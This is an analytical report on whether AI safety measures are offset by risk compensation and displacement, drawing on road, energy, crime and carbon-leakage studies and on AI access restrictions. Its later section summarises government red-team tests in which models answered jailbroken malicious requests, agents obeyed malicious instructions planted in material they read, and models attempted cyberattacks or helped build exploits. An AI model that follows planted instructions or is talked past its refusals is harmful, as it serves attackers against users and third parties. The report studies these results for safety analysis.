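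None of these results can be converted into a rebound figure, because that requires knowing how many errors get through. Suppose a programmer catches 60% of the mistakes in AI-written code, so 40% survive. A scanner that removes half of the mistakes first should reduce this to 20%. If the programmer relaxes and catches only 40% of what is left, 30% of the original mistakes survive, so half the expected reduction is lost and rebound is 50%. If the programmer catches only 20%, the scanner achieves nothing. Trust ratings can't replace these catch rates, but an experiment could measure them quite easily by planting known mistakes and telling only some programmers about the scanner.

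### A race with adjustable danger

A laboratory game about AI development does have the necessary numbers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, pairs of players ran rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

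A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 90%, 60% or 10%, depending on the pair. Lowering the maximum is like making the technology safer, and players could respond by choosing Unsafe more often.

Players hardly chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was lower. The 338 players analysed chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 64.0% when it was 10%. If winners chose Unsafe about as often as everyone else, multiplying each share by its maximum gives the average risk a winner would face.

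| Maximum risk falls from | Risk before | Risk after, same behaviour | Risk after, actual behaviour | Rebound | Highest possible rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 50.8% | 33.8% | 33.5% | −2% | 155% |
| 60% to 10% | 33.5% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 3% | 16% |
| 90% to 10% | 50.8% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 2% | 10% |

The last column shows what would have happened if every player had responded by always choosing Unsafe. When the maximum risk falls to 10%, nobody can face more than that, so a large rebound is impossible in the game. The low figures in the second and third rows are therefore weak evidence of how strongly people compensate.

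The first row is more informative. The improvement there would have backfired if players had raised their share of Unsafe choices from 56% to about 85%, but they didn't raise it at all. Fernández Domingos and Han had also planned this comparison in advance. Because the samples were small, the true rebound could be as high as roughly a fifth, but a backfire is very unlikely under these conditions.

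The increase to 64% at the lowest risk is harder to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The increase was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after they excluded the first round and adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

Players responded more to their rivals' choices than to the size of the danger. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This suggests that a measure that gets one company to act safely might also encourage its rival to do so, as restraint did in some of Gan's models. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

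### From players to developers

All of these tasks are short. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which tests how people treat an AI's advice after it has sometimes declined to give any, each participant makes eight decisions in about 15 minutes. Trammell expected compensation to take time, because developers have to change their plans first. Users may also need weeks to learn that a safeguard works and they can relax, or to start ignoring a warning they noticed at first.

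The stakes were also low, since the balloon money was imaginary and players in the race game could earn a bonus of at most £5. Behaviour in such games still has some connection with real-life risk-taking. *Risk Taking by Adolescents with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* cites correlations of 0.28 to 0.44 between balloon scores and young adults' own reports of smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling. Even at the highest correlation, balloon scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in these reports.

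More reliance on an AI doesn't always mean more harm. If a safeguard makes the AI's advice more accurate than the user's own judgement, following that advice more often will usually prevent mistakes. Researchers who count every increase in reliance as rebound will exaggerate the problem. They need to know how often people follow wrong advice and how much harm results.

Rebound could be smaller or larger among developers than among these participants. It could be smaller because a player in the race game bears the whole loss from a setback, and so may have more caution to give up than a developer whose failures largely hurt other people. It could be larger because a developer can keep adding users, countries and capabilities for years, while the most risk a player can take is to choose Unsafe in every round. The developer therefore has far more room to offset a safety improvement by taking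 more risk than anyone in these experiments had.

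## Measured rebound and displacement on roads, in energy, crime and climate policy

Outside AI, researchers have spent about fifty years measuring how people respond to safety rules, efficient machines, police patrols and carbon prices. They have followed real drivers, households, offenders and factories, often for years, so their results are better evidence of lasting behaviour than those from a 15-minute game. The measured offsets range from almost nothing to more than 100%.

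### Seat belts and brakes

In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars. To measure the benefit, Sam Peltzman asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The assistant could find no difference from the actual rate, Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016). Fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were being killed, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers who felt protected drove more aggressively.

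Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used overly aggregated death rates and poor proxies. For example, his death rates combined motorcycles with cars, which can hide what happened to either. When Robertson corrected for this and dropped the worst proxies, Peltzman's own model showed that regulation had saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran the model on richer data and found little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the direct effect of the safety devices was far larger.

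All of these studies had to estimate the counterfactual baseline from national trends. Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times from December 1984 onwards. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who don't wear seat belts, so a belt law can affect them only by changing how other people drive. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among them should rise. They found no significant increase, while deaths among car occupants fell.

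Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier studies had found compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so high belt use and high death rates tend to occur together even if belts save lives. When Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, the apparent compensation disappeared.

Cohen and Einav estimate that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's estimate was 5,536. Rebound probably doesn't explain the gap, because more careless driving should also have killed more pedestrians, and it didn't. A likelier reason is that cautious people, who crash less often, are the most likely to obey a belt law. Safeguards that AI users can switch off may also achieve less than expected, even if nobody takes more risk, because the users who leave them on may be the ones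 who were already careful.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the result and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most of the paper's estimates show no effect on people outside the car. A few show one, mainly when they give populous states more weight, so there may be some compensation, but far less than Peltzman claimed.

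Brakes are a different story. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, sorts two dozen changes by a simple formula:

Actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change

If nobody responds, *f* is zero. If *f* is −0.3, the response cancels 30% of the benefit, and if *f* is below −1, the measure backfires. In one experiment, drivers chose when to pull out in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, a rebound of 74%. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned drivers taxis with or without anti-lock brakes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes overall as those without. They had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, but the extra crashes were milder than the ones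 the brakes prevented.

Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but each pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. The paint seems to have reassured pedestrians without making drivers more careful.

Evans's rule of thumb from such cases is that drivers respond strongly to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or grip, but not to changes they can't see, such as reinforced doors. They also respond little to protection that matters only in a crash. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, but a driver goes years without crashing and so is rarely reminded of the difference.

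### Racing drivers

Motor racing comes closer to a controlled experiment. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the rules dictate the safety equipment and every accident is recorded. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers take more risks when their cars are safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) gives their main estimate, that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more accidents, each 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, and rebound is 18%. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports that Andrew Maness studied 662 later races and found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8%. By the same calculation, rebound would be up to about a third.

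*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Changes in driver behavior may have completely offset the safety benefit.

Some of the risk also moved to other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear head and neck restraints. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents became more frequent and the danger to spectators and pit crews increased. However, the Washington Times (2001) reported that 42 of the 43 drivers in the top series already wore such a device regularly when NASCAR introduced the rule, so a comparison of races before and after it may pick up other changes in the sport.

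Compensation is probably larger in racing because driving slightly faster can win the race, whereas it saves an ordinary commuter only a minute or two. Evans doubted that we could learn much about commuters from racing, since drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile. Racing drivers may be the better comparison for AI companies competing to release the best model, although the drivers, unlike the companies, risk their own lives.

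### Energy, in one household and in the whole economy

Estimates of rebound in energy use depend heavily on which effects they count. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) reviewed the evidence, starting with direct rebound, where people use something more because it has become more efficient. Most studies infer it from how people respond to prices. If the fuel cost of a mile falls by 10% and people drive 2% further, rebound is about 20%. The more reliable studies of petrol and electricity put direct rebound between 5% and 40%, mostly below 25%.

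Rebound is harder to measure in real programmes because the new machine usually differs from the old one in more than efficiency. In one field experiment, households that received efficient washing machines did only slightly more washing, but the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes. In a Mexican programme that helped people replace old appliances, new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7%, and households that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that efficiency alone didn't cause the increase, and that bigger or better appliances and the extra money from the subsidy contributed. Similarly, AI safeguards often arrive in a new model that is also more capable, and any increase in use after such a release is a poor measure of rebound from the safeguard.

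People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make or run, which adds perhaps 5% to 15%. Then there is the effect on prices. If American cars burn less oil, the world price falls and everybody else buys more. The size of this effect is roughly

Share offset = demand response / (demand response + supply response)

where each response is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. With a demand response of 0.4 and a supply response of 1.0, the offset is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. Gillingham and colleagues think 20% to 30% is likely for oil. If producers barely adjusted their output, it could reach 76%, but it can't exceed 100%, so this mechanism can't cause a backfire by itself.

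Only economic growth could cause backfire, in which an efficiency gain increases total energy use. Cheaper energy services may make whole industries expand or lead to new inventions, as Jevons expected. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, but also hardly any solid evidence about growth, because nobody can observe how the world economy would have developed without the efficiency gain.

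In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of entire economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. That is higher than Gillingham and colleagues' figure, but the two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Adding Gillingham and colleagues' three typical ranges already gives 30% to 70%, although the parts overlap and a simple sum overstates the total. Brockway and colleagues also include studies that simulate responses across the economy over long periods, whereas Gillingham and colleagues give most weight to effects measured against a credible comparison group. Gillingham and colleagues therefore have the best evidence, but on the smallest part of the problem. Simulations cover the rest, and their results depend on what the modeller assumes about how easily firms can swap energy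 for labour and machinery.

### Crime that moves around the corner

When police crack down on one street, offenders may simply go to the next. Criminologists test for this with three areas: the target A, a nearby buffer zone B that offenders might move to, and a control area C that is far enough away to be unaffected. They count crimes before the measure (0) and after it (1), then calculate the *weighted displacement quotient*, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003:

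(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Here is an invented example:

| | Crimes before | Crimes after | Share of control before | Share of control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 200 | 108 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Buffer (B) | 150 | 153 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 | | |

The quotient is 0.02/−0.08 = −0.25. Crime was falling by 10% anyway, so without the measure the target would have had 180 crimes and the buffer 135. The measure prevented 72 crimes in the target and moved 18 into the buffer, offsetting a quarter of the gain. Little of this displacement is visible in the raw counts, because the buffer had only three more crimes than before.

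The first step is to check that crime in the target fell relative to the control. If it did, a negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means a spillover benefit. At −1 displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the measure backfires. If crime in the target rose instead, the signs flip and the quotient is misleading.

Crime displacement has been less common than many people expected. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and a spillover benefit in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to calculate an overall result, any displacement tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure. Offenders may not know exactly where a measure stops, or may not think the next street is worth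 the trouble. *Hot spots policing and crime reduction* (Braga and colleagues, 2019), a review of 65 studies of police patrols at crime hot spots, also found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

A very large experiment then suggested the opposite. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Bogotá that assigned 1,919 streets at random to extra police patrols, better city services such as lighting and cleaning, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2% or 3%. Murders and rapes may have fallen by 5% across the city, though this evidence is weaker. The researchers suggest that thieves who plan their crimes can move them to another street, but that violence in the heat of the moment doesn't move in this way.

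That distinction matters for AI because a teenager who is upset at midnight and gets no harmful answer from one chatbot may well not look for another, while someone running a fraud operation will. The criminologists' method carries over less well, because an online service has no neighbouring streets to use as a buffer. An analyst has to guess which other services people would turn to, and leaving any out will make displacement look smaller than it is.

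### Factories and carbon prices

If one country makes polluting more expensive, production may move to countries where polluting is cheaper. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. A charge on the carbon in imports lowered the average to 6%.

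Several researchers have since looked for leakage in company records and found none. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 covered by the European Union's carbon market. These companies already had sites abroad and could have shifted production easily, but the researchers found no sign that they moved emissions out of Europe.

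The models may still be right. Carbon was cheap in those years, and Europe gave heavy industry many of its permits free, so companies had little reason to move. The models often simulate much stricter policies. They also include an effect through fuel prices: when one region burns less, world prices fall and other regions burn more. Comparing regulated with unregulated companies can't detect this effect, because both face the same world price.

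Other observational work has found a lot of leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that the carbon in everything they consumed, including imports, did not fall. By that measure, leakage offset the entire domestic cut. However, China's manufacturing exports were growing rapidly in the same years, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, found that, under California's carbon market, companies short of money moved production to similar, underused plants in other states, and their total emissions rose. Companies with easier access to money did not move production in this way, but they did not cut their total emissions either.

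### Comparing the fields

| Field | Typical share offset | Surprises | Main method | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Close to zero | Much less compensation than Peltzman claimed | States that passed laws at different times | 15 to 37 years |
| Motor racing | About 20% to 35% in NASCAR; up to 100% in early Formula One | Danger moved to spectators and pit crews | Accident records | One to two decades |
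| Energy, direct | 5% to 25% | Electricity use rose after Mexicans replaced air conditioners | Responses to prices; field experiments | Months to a few years |
| Energy, whole economy | Over 50% | Much larger than direct rebound | Mostly simulations | Years to decades |
| Crime | No reliable average; displacement in 26% of observations | Spillover benefits just as common; the reverse in Bogotá | Target, buffer and control areas; randomised trials | Often months |
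| Carbon leakage | 5% to 25% in models; from none to all in observed cases | None found among multinationals in Europe | Simulations; company and trade records | Years |

As a rough summary, offsets in this table are usually well under half. But the low figures come mostly from studies with short periods or narrow boundaries, and the highest come from the widest boundaries or the strongest competition. Four conditions seem to go with large offsets, and some apply to AI better than others.

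**Easy substitution** has the best support as a cause of displacement. Property crime moved in Bogotá, and Californian companies moved production when they had a similar, underused plant elsewhere. Many AI users can switch even more easily, by opening another website, because rival products are similar for ordinary chat, role-play and coding help. Switching is harder when only one company offers a capability, as when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group and a hacker who wanted that model's skills had no equivalent. Such restrictions displace little at first and more as rivals catch up, so an estimate of displacement should state the date it applies to.

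The theory that **unmet demand** increases rebound is convincing, but the evidence for it is weaker. A household has only so many dirty clothes, which limits how much extra washing a better machine can cause. Rebound should be larger in poorer countries, where many people can't yet afford all the energy they want. But the estimates Gillingham and colleagues collected for such countries are in about the same range as those for rich ones, and most rest on poor data. In AI, the demand most relevant to rebound is demand held back by fear of harm. Hospitals or schools that would adopt a chatbot as soon as they trusted it are a large source of this demand.

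Rivalry probably explains much of the difference in how racing drivers and commuters respond to safer cars, and AI developers also have rivals. But safer cars lead racing drivers to take more risks because fear of injury had been restraining them. AI developers may be much less restrained to begin with, so safety measures may increase their risk-taking less. Players in the laboratory race game also responded more to their opponents than to the size of the danger.

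**Long time spans** give people more ways to respond. When petrol gets cheaper, a commuter can drive more this week, buy a bigger car in a few years and eventually move further from work. Gillingham and colleagues expect long-run responses to be larger, but trust the long-run estimates less. AI companies can respond faster than commuters or steelmakers. Anthropic, for example, went from a restricted release to a public one in under three months. A year-long study might therefore capture much of a developer's immediate response, but it would miss slower responses, such as an investor funding a less careful laboratory or a government relaxing a rule.

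Evans's point about visibility also applies to AI safeguards. Users have little reason to take more risk because of a background filter they can't notice, but the developer knows what the filter does and can plan its next release around it. A study of users could therefore find no compensation even if most of the rebound occurred in the developer's launch decisions.

The averages are most misleading where one person or company could cause the whole harm. Burglaries are numerous and roughly alike, so if a quarter of them move elsewhere, about a quarter of the benefit is lost. But suppose a developer stops answering detailed questions about viruses, and of the 1,000 users affected, ten switch to an open-weight model and the rest give up. Displacement is 1% by head count, but 100% by harm if the only user who wanted to make a weapon is among the ten and the other model is just as helpful. Conversely,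 if 999 students switch and the would-be attacker gives up, the safeguard keeps its entire benefit.

An average across many measures has a similar weakness. A city that runs twenty burglary schemes can tolerate one that backfires. But suppose nineteen AI safety measures each lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the twentieth raises it by 2 points by leading a developer to release something they would otherwise have withheld. The total risk is then 0.1 points higher than before, even though nineteen of the twenty measures worked.

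## What happened when access to AI was restricted

Since 2023, regulators and companies have several times cut some people off from an AI product while similar people elsewhere kept it. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it creates an unplanned comparison group. Not all of these restrictions were safety measures. Italy's regulator was worried about privacy, and American companies stay out of some countries for legal and political reasons. But the people who lost access had the same options as users of a product that has become stricter. They could find a way back in, switch to something else or do without.

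### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Other European countries kept access throughout.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The chance that an Italian programmer released a new software version fell by about half for two business days. The drop occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

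A year later the same two economists replaced this paper, including its finding of a 50% fall, with a larger study. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes or had been distracted by it. A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity immediately dropped by 8.7%.

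Output is a poor measure of displacement because it would hold steady if programmers switched to another tool, but also if ChatGPT had never helped them much. Several other tools were available, including GitHub's own Copilot.

Attempts to get around the ban are more informative. A virtual private network (VPN) lets someone in Rome browse as if from Paris. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than an estimate based on other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches fell because people had found a way in. That is plausible, but people who gave up would also have stopped searching, and neither figure measures the share of Italy's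 ChatGPT users who got back in.

Someone who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN is using the same product with the same risks, so this kind of displacement can at most cancel a restriction's benefit, unless the VPN adds risks of its own. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank critical of online age checks, warns that some free VPNs have serious privacy and security problems. Italy's ban was meant to protect personal data, but it may have exposed more of the data of Italians who installed one of these VPNs.

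### Age checks, on pornography sites and companion apps

American age-verification laws provide a longer and larger test. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Three years later, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Some sites complied and others ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to track the two largest pornography sites in the United States, only one of which complied with state age-verification laws. For each state with a law, they built a comparison from states without one, and they repeated the analysis under many assumptions. Three months after a law passed, searches for the complying site were down 51%, searches for the other site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

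The 51% fall in searches for the complying site and the 48% rise for the other site are measured from different starting levels, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the laws achieved. If both sites began with 100 visits and visits follow searches, the complying site lost 51 and the other gained 48, so 94% of the lost visits moved there. If the second site began with 25 visits, it gained 12, or 24% of the loss. Smaller sites may have picked up more of the lost visits. Lang and colleagues conclude that total consumption probably fell, so some people seem to have stopped or cut down.

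The 51% is uncertain too. Someone who connects through a VPN can appear to Google to be in another state, which would make the fall in their home state look bigger than it was. Some visitors also never got the chance to prove their age. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a news report that Pornhub was blocked in 23 states by February 2026. Blocking a site altogether probably drives away more people than an age check does.

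A more basic problem with using these figures to judge the laws is that searches don't reveal anyone's age, and the laws were meant to protect minors. An adult who switches sites to avoid showing an ID adds nothing to the harm the laws were aimed at, although the new site may be worse in other ways. The laws worked much better than the figures suggest if most of those who switched were adults and most of the minors gave up, and much worse if it was the other way round.

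For Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, the evidence described earlier that users moved to other apps comes from Reddit threads and from founders of small rival apps, who benefit from sounding popular. The pornography figures make it more believable that a large share of the lost chats moved, but we can't use them to estimate that share because the two cases differ. Adults could still use the pornography site that complied by showing an ID, while a 15-year-old could keep open-ended chat on Character.AI only by lying about their age. Teenagers had also formed attachments to particular characters that rival apps may not be able to reproduce.

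The state laws apply only to sites where more than about a third of the material is sexual, so one likely destination for users who leave those sites is Reddit, which has plenty of sexual material but is exempt. A law that covered only "companion apps" would similarly leave out general chatbots that can play the same romantic role if a user asks.

### Where American chatbots are missing

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot and releases its models as open weights. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share in each country. The estimated share was high where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited, and low in North America and Europe.

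| | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% |
| World | not given | 16.3% |

Microsoft sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek and has an interest in persuading Washington that Chinese AI is gaining ground. Its estimates start from diagnostic data that some Windows users share. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the estimates, warns that this data is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. A Ghanaian expert quoted in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, where Microsoft had also reported strong growth for DeepSeek.

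Even if the shares are right, they don't measure displacement, which depends on what these people would have used if American chatbots had been available. Many Belarusians might have chosen DeepSeek anyway, because it is free and doesn't require a credit card. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that DeepSeek was often popular where it came as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

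In China, DeepSeek seems to have attracted many people who weren't using a chatbot at all. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI use there rose from 8% of working-age people to 20% after DeepSeek launched its new model in January 2025, while American use stayed at about 25%. (Microsoft later put China at 16.3% for the second half of the year, so either use fell back or one of the estimates is off.)

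The last column of the table suggests that restrictions also leave many people without AI. Belarus, Cuba and Russia all have about half the world's average rate of use or less. But other factors also keep use low. Only 6.6% of working-age people used AI in Armenia, which has access to American chatbots and about the same income per head as Belarus. The gap may be closing. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people using AI had grown since mid-2025 by 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. A study that counted only people who switched to a substitute in the first year would miss those who went without AI at first and switched later.

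Large companies can get around regional restrictions without switching models. Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, reports that TikTok's Chinese owner was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve the Chinese market directly. A list of OpenAI's direct customers would show no use in China. Whether buying through Microsoft changes the risk depends on whether Microsoft watches for misuse as closely as OpenAI would.

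### How much safer one service is than another

The most direct comparison of safeguards comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training to refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read, for example by sending phishing emails.

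The first result also gives a ratio of about 12 (94 divided by 8), but it covers only malicious requests, which most people never send. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot gives them bad medical advice or encourages a delusion, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek is 12 times as dangerous.

Even for attackers, the ratio shrinks if they keep trying. Suppose an attacker has an 8% chance of getting an answer from the American model with each new jailbreak, and the attempts are independent. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With DeepSeek it is practically 100%, so the ratio drops from 12 to 1.8. In reality the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a developer might suspend the account after the third one, which would push the ratio back up.

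A less capable model's answers are also less useful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models, with some of their safeguards switched off for the test, completed 28.5. A skilled attacker loses a lot of capability by switching from an unguarded American model to Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is still much more useful to an attacker than a public American model that refuses to help, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

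The ratio can also differ greatly between tests of the same model, so the ratio from one test can't be used for another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated another Chinese open-weight model. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build a working exploit step by step when nobody said it was for a crime. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

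CAISI tested the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that the developers add to their own services, and it says that results on those services might be different. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether. The tests are therefore not a very good guide to what either a casual user of DeepSeek's website or a determined attacker could get from the models.

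CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results then sat for months while the department's leaders hesitated. This doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and the GLM-5.2 assessment includes findings favorable to a Chinese company. Chinese testers have also found weaknesses in Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a Chinese research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2025 and rated nine medium risk and only three low risk. It did not test American models alongside them, so its ratings can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two countries'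 models.

### A range for Belarus

Under the break-even condition, a restriction backfires if the share that moves, multiplied by its relative risk, is greater than 1. Belarus allows a rough test of this condition because it isn't on Misra and colleagues' list of countries with thin data.

If Microsoft's market shares count users, about 4.7% of working-age Belarusians used DeepSeek in late 2025 (56% of the 8.4% who used AI) and 3.7% used something else. Suppose the others used American chatbots through VPNs. In Moldova, where incomes are slightly lower and American chatbots are available, 17.0% of people used AI. If Belarus would have matched Moldova using American chatbots alone, the restrictions kept 13.3% of the working-age population from using those chatbots, and the 4.7% who used DeepSeek instead make up 35% of that group. If half of DeepSeek's users would have chosen it anyway, the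 share that moved to DeepSeek falls to 21%. At the other extreme, if Belarus would have had no more AI users without the restrictions than it has now, all of the lost use moved to DeepSeek.

The table combines this range with three values for DeepSeek's relative risk. The value of 12 is CAISI's jailbreak ratio used without adjustment, 1.8 applies to an attacker who tries ten times, and 0.5 is a guess for attacks where DeepSeek's weaker abilities matter more than its weaker safeguards.

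| Relative risk of DeepSeek | If 21% of lost use moved | If all of it moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk falls by 90% of the direct effect | Risk falls by 50% of the direct effect |
| 1.8 | Falls by 62% | Rises by 80% |
| 12 | Rises by 152% | Rises by 1,100% |

The number of people who moved affects the sign only in the middle row. In the other two rows, the relative risk alone determines the sign, so for most purposes another safeguard test would be more useful than a better count of Belarusian DeepSeek users. The percentages also don't measure the size of the direct effect. If American chatbots would have caused very little serious harm in Belarus, even a rise of 1,100% is small in absolute terms.

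Displacement can lower risk when a restriction applies to the less safe service. ClickOrlando reports that Australia, Germany and the United States have all tried to limit the use of DeepSeek. Anyone who switched to a chatbot with better safeguards as a result increased the safety benefit of those limits. But DeepSeek was also competing with established rivals in those countries, so its low share there can't be due to the limits alone.

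### Chips and copying

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the development of powerful Chinese models. Displacement here would mean that Chinese developers made up for the missing chips with domestic ones, more efficient methods or copying.

Chinese developers have kept improving their models. CAISI (2026) judged in May that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and some of them weren't public, but both parties have a stake in the answer. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the overall ability of an American model from six months earlier.

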